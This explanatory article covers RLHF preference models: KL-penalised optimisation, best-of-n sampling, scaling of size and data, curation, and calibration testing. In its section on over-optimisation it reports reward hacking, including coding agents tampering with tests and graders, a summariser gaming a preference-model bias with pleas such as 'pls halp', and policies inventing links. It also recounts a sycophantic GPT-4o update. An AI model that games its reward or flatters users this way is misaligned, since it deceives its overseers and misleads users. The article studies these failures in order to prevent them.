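# Preference model scaling and over-optimisation in RLHF with a KL penalty

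## What a preference model is and what the KL penalty does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model (often called a reward model), learns from these choices to score any response, and the language model then trains to raise that score. The score only estimates what people would choose, so with enough training the language model can produce responses that score very well but that people dislike. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

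*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides an early demonstration with human raters. The OpenAI team trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To find out how far they could optimise against a preference model, they trained a range of summarisers, with KL penalties of different strengths, against an early version that had 1.3 billion parameters and had learned from about 47,000 comparisons. Labellers then compared each summariser's output with the summaries that the posters had written.

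Under light optimisation the labellers liked the summaries better than before. Under heavier optimisation their approval fell below what the preference model predicted, and eventually they tended to prefer the summaries with lower scores. Samples from a heavily optimised model are odd. Where a human had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics, the model wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continued in the same style. Most of the printed samples end in a plea such as "pls halp".

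The plea probably comes from a bias in the preference model. In a separate test, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the posters are not asking for advice. A 1.3-billion-parameter preference model from the same project scored the version with the question higher about two times in three. Such a bias does limited damage when the model ranks ordinary summaries, but a summariser trained on the score can raise it on every post by adding a similar question.

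These results come from one task and one fairly weak preference model, with language models from 2020. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later publicly rebuilt the whole pipeline and confirmed that the gains from RLHF grow with model size. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, saw the same rise and fall when they replaced the human raters with a larger "gold" preference model.

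### The three stages of RLHF

Training starts from a language model that has learned to predict the next token on a large body of text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on good examples of the task, such as human-written summaries. They keep a frozen copy of the result, the reference policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever produces the actions, which here are responses.)

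The second stage produces the preference model. The developers sample responses, show labellers two at a time for the same prompt, and record which one they choose. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 such comparisons. The labels are noisy, and two of their labellers given the same pair agreed about 72% of the time.

The third stage trains a copy of the reference policy. This policy writes a response, the preference model scores the complete text, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues ran this loop for a million responses. The preference model stays fixed throughout, so it isn't corrected when the policy drifts towards text that no labeller judged. Developers can then collect comparisons on the new policy's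 output and train again. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did so roughly every week in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### From comparisons to scores

A preference model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. To connect that number with human choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as

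P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

The training loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response the labeller chose. Suppose the labeller chose A. If the model scored A and B equally, P is one half and the loss is 0.69. If it scored A two points higher than B, the loss is 0.13, and if it scored A two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. Each pair's contribution to the update is proportional to 1 − P, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently hardly change the parameters.

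The formula uses only differences in score, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Adding ten to the score of every response to one prompt also changes nothing, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore has meaning only relative to a chosen zero. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero, while Gao and colleagues used the average score of the untrained policy's responses.

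The difference between two responses' scores, Δr, determines the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. A difference of one point corresponds to a 73% probability, two points to 88% and three to 95%. Score differences can also be converted to Elo points, the rating scale from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Setting the odds, exp(Δr), equal to 10^(ΔElo/400) gives 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points per point of score, the conversion Bai and colleagues use.

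All of this assumes that the predicted probabilities match the observed ones. Bai and colleagues found that the two matched very well for preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. But they tested this on responses like those in the training data. They also report significant failures once RLHF pushes a policy towards much higher scores, where a three-point lead no longer implies that 95% of people would prefer the higher-scoring response.

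### KL divergence and the penalised objective

The KL divergence of a policy π from the reference policy π_ref, for a given prompt, is

K = E[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ], with responses y drawn from π.

The KL divergence K is the average, over responses sampled from the trained policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under that policy than under the reference. Its unit is the nat. At K = 1, the policy's typical response is about e ≈ 2.7 times more likely than under the reference, and at K = 19 it is about 180 million times more likely. The logarithm adds up over tokens, so for a 40-token summary, 19 nats is only about half a nat per token.

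Because the KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own samples, it penalises dropping responses the reference would give much less than favouring responses the reference would rarely give. If the policy drops responses that make up half of the reference's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. It rises to 13.8 nats if the policy always gives one response to which the reference assigned a probability of one in a million.

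The usual objective of the third stage is the expected proxy reward minus the divergence, weighted by a coefficient λ:

maximise E[r] − λ·K.

The coefficient is the number of points by which the preference model's score must rise to offset one extra nat of KL divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses close to the text the preference model was trained on. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that several alternatives to reinforcement learning aim to solve the same problem, including direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate preference model.

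The optimum has an exact form. For one prompt, define

Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) and π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where the sum runs over all responses and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms of the second definition gives

r(y) = λ·log( π_λ(y)/π_ref(y) ) + λ·log Z.

Put this expression for r into the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

E[r] − λ·K = λ·log Z − λ·KL(π ‖ π_λ).

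The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the last term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the unique best policy. This policy, often called the tilted policy, is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/λ) and then rescaled.

To see what the tilt does, suppose the reference policy can give only three responses, A, B and C. The preference model scores A and B correctly but greatly overrates C, which the policy rarely gives and people like least.

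| | Reference policy | Tilted, λ = 2 | Tilted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (proxy score 0, true value 0) | 60% | 46% | 2% |
| B (proxy score 1, true value 1) | 39% | 49% | 9% |
| C (proxy score 4, true value −1) | 1% | 6% | 90% |
| Mean proxy score | 0.43 | 0.71 | 3.67 |
| Mean true value | 0.38 | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| K (nats) | 0 | 0.08 | 3.83 |

At λ = 2, the tilt multiplies C's odds against A by e² ≈ 7.4. C starts with so little probability that it stays rare, so the policy shifts mostly from A to B and true quality improves. At λ = 0.5, the multiplier is e⁸ ≈ 3,000, and the policy produces mostly C, with a very high proxy score. Both columns are exact optima of the penalised objective, so a poor training algorithm did not cause the bad result at λ = 0.5.

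Real runs use much smaller coefficients. Stiennon and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter policies against their early preference model with λ at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and the policies ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The largest total penalty, at λ = 0.05, was only 0.95 points of score. At that λ, the exact optimum would favour a response by a factor of e²⁰, nearly 500 million, for each extra point of score, but a real run may stop well short of that. The divergence a policy reaches therefore depends on the length of training as well as on λ.

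A given number of nats is also neither good nor bad in itself. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained against their final, better preference model ended at 18.0 nats, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The "pls halp" samples came from a policy at 250 nats. Many papers plot results against d, the square root of K, because Bai and colleagues found that proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d.

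### Best-of-n sampling

There is a simpler way to optimise against a preference model, with no training of the policy at all. Draw n responses from the reference policy, score them, and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This is best-of-n, and raising n plays the part that lowering λ plays in reinforcement learning. Researchers like it because it is easy to run and because its divergence appears to follow from n alone:

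K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each additional nat of divergence takes nearly three times as many samples.

The formula follows from ranking responses by score. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's output that scores no higher than a given response. If no two responses tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw, and the largest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by this density. The divergence is the average of the density's logarithm, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], where E[log u] is −1/n for the largest of n draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) evaluates the same integral and derives matching results for other measures of divergence.

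Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound, though papers had quoted it as an equality for some years. A language model has a finite set of likely responses, and once the n draws begin to repeat each other, more draws change little. In their counter-example, the model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The policy can at most give the better one every time, which is a divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, yet the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and grows without limit. In the three-response example, best-of-16 has a true divergence of 1.06 nats, while the formula gives 1.8.

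They also show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two draws from the reference policy are identical, so the formula is close whenever n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below one. For n = 1,000, every response must have a probability far below one in a million. Long free-form answers will often meet this condition, but short factual answers won't, and for those a plot of reward against the formula's K overstates how far the policy has moved.

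Best-of-n and the tilted policy are similar but not equivalent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) writes both as multipliers on the reference probability, n·u^(n−1) for best-of-n and exp(r/λ)/Z for the tilted policy. These are equal only if the score is a linear function of log u. The difference matters when the preference model makes large mistakes, because best-of-n uses only the ranking and can never multiply a probability by more than n, whereas the tilted policy depends on the size of the score. In the example above, best-of-16 picks the bad response C 15% of the time. If the preference model had scored C at 40 instead of 4, that figure would not change, but the tilted policy would choose C almost always, even at λ = 2. The cap rises with n, however, and at n = 1,000 best-of-n also picks C almost every time.

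Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and PPO at equal average proxy reward. Labellers rated the two methods' summaries similar in quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from the reference policy. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

### Over-optimisation, overfitting and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, this takes the form of over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

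Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on fresh examples of the same task. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, distinguishes the two by what a held-out test would show. An over-optimised policy passes such a test because its responses to new prompts also score well with the preference model. The score no longer reflects what people want, and testing on more prompts from the same source would not reveal this. Older papers do not keep the terms separate. Stiennon and colleagues call their own falling curve overfitting, and Bai and colleagues use the word for a policy whose score rises on the preference model it trained against but not on an independent one.

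Overfitting can still contribute. Lambert, following a 2023 talk by John Schulman, lists three sources of error: the preference model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may have overfitted the comparisons it was trained on, and the policy may train too hard against it. Better data helps with overfitting but cannot by itself stop the policy from training too hard.

Reward hacking is a wider term for earning reward through a flaw in how the reward is set up. Bai and colleagues class their own RLHF failures as reward hacking, but it can also occur without a preference model. Lambert's current examples are agents that exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task. When a coding agent tampers with its tests, it exploits a flaw in a program, and there may be no gradual rise and fall in quality to measure.

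The boundary is less clear in deployed systems, where several rewards act together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed nearly anything they said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's account of the company's post-mortem, a reward learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards during training. The new version scored well on offline benchmarks, and users in trial comparisons preferred it. Expert testers had said it "felt off", but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release.

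## Choosing the preference model's size and its training data

A preference model makes fewer mistakes if it is larger or has learned from more comparisons. Developers pay for a comparison once, when someone labels it, but a larger model costs more every time it scores a response, and one RLHF run may need a million scores. Developers can also pay for more careful labels instead of more labels.

Much of the early evidence comes from Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues trained seven preference models in 2022 and measured how accuracy changed with size and data. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. More recent work used far more data and found that these effects depend on what the preference model has to judge and who labelled the comparisons.

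### Three stages of training

Each Anthropic model was first trained to predict text, then on a large set of comparisons taken from public websites (preference pretraining), and finally on comparisons made by crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues made only one pass (one epoch) through the data at each stage, to limit overfitting. They also lowered the learning rate at each stage, to one tenth of the text-prediction rate for preference pretraining and one hundredth of it for the crowdworker comparisons.

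The crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. Most experiments used about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

Preference pretraining makes these expensive labels go further. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built millions of pairs from StackExchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. Each pair had a better text, A, and a worse one, B. They found that it was best not to train on "A beats B" directly, and split each pair into two:

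- A with the label "good" should score higher than A with the label "bad".
- B with the label "bad" should score higher than B with the label "good".

The model then learns whether a text is good or bad, without placing all texts on one scale. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs from a new task, models pretrained this way were on average about five percentage points more accurate than models pretrained on direct rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was two points. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a ranking from one website has to partly unlearn it when the new task ranks texts differently, and an experiment on synthetic data appeared to support this explanation.

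With 500 fine-tuning pairs, preference pretraining clearly helped models above about one billion parameters but had no visible effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Pretraining on public votes can therefore replace some paid comparisons if the model is large enough to benefit.

### Doubling the data or doubling the model

For the helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out pairs roughly follows

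accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015·log(M/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and M the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would thus pick the response that the crowdworker chose 72% of the time.

Doubling the data adds 0.015·log 2 to the accuracy, and doubling the parameters adds 0.007·log 2. Doubling the data therefore raises accuracy about 2.1 times (15/7) as much as doubling the parameters, whatever the base of the logarithm. If the logarithm is natural, as it is elsewhere in the paper, the gains are 1.0 and 0.5 percentage points. A developer would need a model 2^(15/7) ≈ 4.4 times as large to match the gain from doubling the data.

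Stiennon and colleagues had found the opposite ranking two years earlier, with seven preference models that judged summaries.

| | Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Bai and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
| Parameters | 160 million to 13 billion | 13 million to 52 billion |
| Comparisons | 8,000 to 64,000 | Up to about 90,000 |
| Gain from doubling the data | 1.1 points | 1.0 points |
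| Gain from doubling the parameters | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |

The two teams' estimates of the gain from doubling the data are close, but their estimates of the gain from doubling the model's size differ by a factor of nearly four. The summarisation data may partly explain this difference. When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on it, the regular trend broke down, and the learning curves changed fairly sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. Stiennon and colleagues' models fall on both sides of that jump, which would make the average gain per doubling look larger. Bai and colleagues guess that the jump is related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. Whatever the cause, a developer can't safely assume that a doubling will bring the same gain on one task as on another.

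Noisy labels also make these gains look smaller than they are. If each label matches the majority view with probability q, independently of the others, two labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The 72% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' labellers then implies q ≈ 0.83. Even a model that always picked the majority's choice would match only 83% of the labels, and each percentage point gained in agreement with the majority would add only 2q − 1 ≈ 0.66 points to the measured accuracy. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers, for which the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 75% and a measured gain of 0.51 points. These figures are rough, since some pairs are much harder to judge than others, but such a ceiling means that neither trend can continue for long. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model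 was already approaching the accuracy of a single human.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues' formula covers only helpfulness data. The trends were less regular on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data because the two goals conflict.

To measure the conflict, they trained models on 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of helpfulness data from none to all in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other kind. A model trained only on helpfulness presumably scores the reply that goes along with the request higher, which is usually the wrong choice when the request is harmful.

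Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. Bai and colleagues saw the same when they kept all the data but gave the harmlessness comparisons more weight in the training loss. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. A weight of 2 or 3 gave the best average over the two tests, which makes sense because the dataset had fewer harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues think that a large model may learn to recognise the kind of request and apply the matching standard.

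Some mixtures of training data cause no conflict. Large models trained on both dialogue and summarisation data did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Extra size is therefore more useful when one preference model has to apply conflicting standards, and the accuracy formula does not include this benefit.

### Very small datasets and repeated passes

Gao and colleagues avoided labelling noise in their study of data size by using a "gold" preference model, which always labelled the response it scored higher as the better one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy preference models of every size did barely better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need much less data to reach the threshold, but Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other results inside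 OpenAI and may be specific to their set-up.

Gao and colleagues tested whether small datasets do worse because they give the model too few training steps. They made four passes through the same comparisons instead of one, and the gold reward of the optimised responses did not change. One pass through four times as many comparisons, which takes the same number of steps, gave a substantially higher gold reward. Training longer on old comparisons therefore can't replace paying for new ones.

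The figure of 2,000 is probably specific to that 2022 set-up, in which the proxy models had at most 3 billion parameters and started from ordinary language models. Askell and colleagues' larger models, after preference pretraining, already improved with 500 pairs.

Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two preference models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one owed its loss to size and the other to data. If so, a developer could increase whichever costs less. The researchers plotted held-out loss against the gold reward reached by best-of-1,000 sampling, for many combinations of size and data, and found what they call weak evidence for the hypothesis. The gold labels were free of noise and human bias, so the test gives little evidence about models that reach the same loss on flawed human labels. Size also changes how soon and how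 steeply true quality falls, and Bai and colleagues found larger preference models more robust during reinforcement learning.

### Which abilities improve with scale

All these results give accuracy as one number. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured separate abilities and found that they respond to scale very differently. Its models had 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and were trained on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counted as the better one.

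The researchers chose StackExchange after training a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On RewardBench, a standard test for preference models, the StackExchange version scored 84.4%, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A version trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%, although the test covers many other subjects, so the quality of the voting seems to matter more than the topic.

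Wang and colleagues then tracked the loss on twelve test sets during training. Models of all three sizes got steadily better at spotting deceptive responses, such as fluent answers with a planted factual error or answers that stray from the question, and the loss on these tests fell as a power law in the amount of data. This is encouraging for RLHF, where a policy can exploit a preference model's failure to spot such responses.

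Recognising correct answers to questions in mathematics, code and science required a large model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on basic programming and following instructions, but became worse on graduate-level science questions and a harder coding test. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. This suggests that a small model may gain nothing from more data of this kind on hard material. A formula that adds a term for size to a term for data can't represent this.

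Training on more forum data did not improve agreement with people's general preferences at any model size. Wang and colleagues tested this with votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena (a site that shows two anonymous answers side by side) and with labels from trained annotators and GPT-4. The loss soon levelled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one.

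Style may explain part of this. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. More training raised the lower figure and left the higher one about the same, so the model came to rely less on length. But many voters like long answers, and a model that has stopped rewarding length will predict their votes less accurately. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-labelled tests. Even with that adjustment, more forum data brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues don't settle on a reason.

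Forum pretraining still helped after fine-tuning on ordinary preference data. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's percentage accuracy for three fine-tuning datasets, first without and then with the forum stage.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Correct mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
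| Fluent but wrong or off-topic answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

The gains are usually largest for the smallest dataset, as Askell and colleagues had found. With forum pretraining, 7,000 pairs gave better results on all four tests than 100,000 pairs without it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because trained annotators labelled the 7,000 pairs, while language models labelled the 100,000. Results on safety tests were mixed, so forum votes can't replace harmlessness data.

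### What curation adds

Most available preference data is unchecked. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and studied how to make them useful. They trained models of only 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

Their curation has two stages. In the first, people verify a small set of pairs, and a group of language models labels a larger set, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples for each new pair. A preference model trained on the machine labels is then tested on the human ones. For every pair it gets wrong, the pipeline fetches up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool for the next round. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

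The second stage is automated. The best preference model so far checks tens of millions of remaining pairs, keeps those whose labels match its prediction, and sends the rest back to the language models for relabelling. A separate preference model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provides another check. In all, 26 million pairs remained.

The extra data helped very little without curation. In an experiment on an earlier pool of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not raise the model's score above what it had reached on its small starting set. Adding curated pairs kept raising the score. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back raised it further, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the curated training set, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70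 billion parameters.

Comparing the final models with earlier ones shows how much the data contributed. Liu and colleagues' earlier preference model, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, averaged 69.1 across seven benchmarks, while the new one built on the same language model averaged 85.8. The new 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2, higher than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model, which averaged 73.8.

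Larger models still scored higher when the data stayed the same. In the series built on Qwen3 language models, the average rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion, with smaller gains at each step. Most of the benefit was on difficult material. One benchmark varies the style of the two responses, so that sometimes the worse one looks better. Between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 55% to 70% on these misleading pairs, but only from 90% to 92% on pairs where the better response also looked better. The starting model also mattered. At 8 billion parameters and with the same data, the Llama version beat the Qwen3 version by 6.5 points, more than the 4.1 points the Qwen3 series gained between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

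These results also qualify Wang and colleagues' finding about general preferences. Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes rose from 65.3% to 70.6% across the Qwen3 series. With Llama, it reached 77.3%, compared with 62.2% for the earlier model on the same base. Agreement with people's general preferences can therefore improve with scale, at least when the training comparisons involve the kind of responses people will judge. StackExchange votes seem to be the wrong training data for predicting these preferences.

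Liu and colleagues also tested which part of the curation raised the average benchmark score, using the first round of the first stage. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised the score 2.3 points above the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points and required few extra resources.

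The annotation procedure made an even larger difference. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points. With notes on the type of task and on what a good answer should contain, they improved it by 1.1 points. With the full protocol, which required a web search for factual claims and running the code for programming questions, they improved it by 3.2 points. The same annotators used all three procedures, each on a different subset of the data. An earlier check had found that the subsets themselves produced differences of up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from plain labelling could be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is unlikely to be.

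### Dividing a budget

The fitted trends give a first estimate of how to divide a budget between parameters (P) and comparisons (M). Suppose that the cost of each is proportional to its number, and that accuracy rises as a·log P + b·log M. An extra dollar then adds a/(amount already spent on parameters) to accuracy if spent on parameters, and b/(amount already spent on comparisons) if spent on comparisons. The budget is best divided when these gains are equal, which happens when spending on parameters and comparisons is in the ratio a to b, whatever the price of each.

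Bai and colleagues' coefficients imply spending 32% of the money on size and the rest on comparisons, while Stiennon and colleagues' imply spending 62% on size. Because these splits differ so much, a developer should measure the trend on their own task before buying most of the data. This need not cost much. Bai and colleagues trained for one pass at a fixed learning rate, so the accuracy curve from a single run showed roughly how accuracy depended on the amount of data. Two or three such runs at different sizes would give both coefficients.

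The calculation is unreliable where the trends are known to fail. If the preference model must judge difficult mathematics or science, Wang and colleagues' results suggest making it large before adding data, or using a program to check the answers where one exists. The same goes for a model that must balance helpfulness against harmlessness. In both cases it is worth first trying several starting models of the same size, which may help more than using a larger one.

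How much to spend on label quality depends on the kind of mistakes labellers make. Random mistakes largely average out, so collecting more comparisons is a good remedy for them. Anthropic's largest preference model learned from crowdworkers' labels, yet on about 320 test pairs it agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Bai and colleagues deliberately preferred a large and varied dataset to a smaller one with more checking.

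Collecting more labels does not average out mistakes that labellers share. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Training on more such labels only makes the preference model favour links more confidently, and a policy can then increase its reward by inventing them. In this case, the money should be spent on checking responses. Liu and colleagues' results suggest giving annotators search tools and a way to run code, and directing them to the kinds of pairs that the current preference model gets wrong.

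It therefore makes sense to start with free forum votes and with public comparisons that an existing preference model has filtered, then pay for a modest set of carefully verified human comparisons. The rest of the budget can go to new comparisons of the responses that the policy will produce, since the number of these comparisons also limits how far training can safely move the policy from the reference policy.

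## Testing a preference model before training against it

Testing a preference model takes much less compute than training a policy against it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the whole benchmark in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about eight minutes to run, while each PPO run occupied 16 GPUs for two days. But tests can only cover responses that already exist, and training will produce new ones. The most informative test responses are therefore those closest to what the policy will write, especially those with the highest scores.

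### Calibration

To check the probabilities that the scores imply, a developer sorts held-out comparisons into bins by score difference, Δ, and computes how often labellers chose the higher-scoring response in each bin. The developer then plots these frequencies against the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^−Δ).

For a bin of 1,000 pairs with score differences of about one point, the formula gives 73.1%, so labellers should have chosen the higher-scoring response in about 731 pairs. If they chose it in 790, the model is under-confident, and if they chose it in 650, it is over-confident. The sampling error is √(0.731 × 0.269/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so chance would rarely produce either result. With only 100 pairs, the error is 4.4 points, and 79 choices out of 100 would be weak evidence of under-confidence. Bai and colleagues held back 35% of their comparisons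 for this test instead of their usual 5%.

Miscalibration also changes the strength of the KL penalty. A 79% choice rate corresponds to a true difference of log(0.79/0.21) ≈ 1.32 points, so an under-confident model that predicts a difference of 1 point places the scores too close together. If the factor is the same in every bin, multiplying all scores by 1.32 corrects them. Without the correction, a λ of 0.05 restrains the policy as much as 0.066 would with calibrated scores, because the optimum depends only on r/λ. Over-confident scores weaken the penalty. The slight under-confidence that Bai and colleagues found in models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data is therefore safer than over-confidence.

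A preference model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell good responses from bad ones. A model that gave all responses nearly the same score and ranked them at random would predict about 50% for every pair, and it would be well calibrated. Measured calibration also depends on which pairs are in the test. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. On these close pairs, people's choices are probably nearer to 50% than the scores imply.

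In a more demanding test after training, crowdworkers compared snapshots of Anthropic's policy from different points in the run. The preference model had significantly overestimated how much people's preference for the policy would grow. Much of the gap came from a difference in the conversations being scored. During the run, the team scored single replies added to conversations that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworker test the snapshots wrote every reply. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' conversations, the predictions were significantly closer. Using only the preference model's choice of winner, and ignoring the size of the score difference, didn't significantly improve the predictions further, so inflated score differences alone can't explain the remaining gap. Calibration tests should therefore use whole conversations with the policy if people will use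 it that way.

### Accuracy among high-scoring responses

Average accuracy can hide weakness in the range that training will reach. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three causes:

- Good responses differ in subtler ways, so judging between them takes more ability.
- The training data contains few very good responses to learn from.
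- Two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores, which makes them harder to tell apart than a random pair.

Pairs with close scores would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model. Pairs that differ by half a point, for example, should give only 62% accuracy. Comparing the measured accuracy at high scores with the accuracy that the score differences predict shows whether this explains the result. If the two match, it does. If measured accuracy is lower, the model is overconfident on those pairs.

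The final Anthropic preference model's accuracy also varied with the source of the responses. It was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the original language model, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling (usually n = 16) and 67% of those from policies that had been through RLHF. The model had trained on comparisons from all three sources, so unfamiliar data alone doesn't explain the decline. A model trained only on comparisons from the original language model would probably do even worse on those from RLHF policies.

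A random test set contains very few of the responses that matter most. Half of the responses that best-of-n selects come from the top 1 − 0.5^(1/n) of the reference policy's output by score. This is the top 4% for n = 16 and the top 0.07% for n = 1,000, which would include only one or two of 2,000 ordinary test responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analysed how the outcome depends on which responses a preference model gets wrong. When the errors affected the best responses, the policy's win rate looked acceptable at small divergences and then collapsed as the divergence grew. A model that ranked the best responses correctly could guide training well even if it ranked the worst ones in reverse order.

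A developer can test a preference model before any reinforcement learning by sampling many responses to each prompt and asking labellers to compare the two it scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit of this kind for best-of-n, which uses labelled responses to check the upper end of the score range and decide how large n may be. If the model fails, developers usually collect new comparisons of high-scoring responses.

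The results should be broken down by type of request, because an average can hide a problem with one type. In an early Anthropic run, the policy's scores on harmful requests reached the upper edge of the range in the harmlessness data, while its scores on ordinary requests remained well within the range of the helpfulness data. Policies from that stage often recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

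### Confident errors

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but a policy can gain fifty times as much reward from an error of five points as from one of a tenth of a point. It is therefore worth sorting the errors by size and reading the largest.

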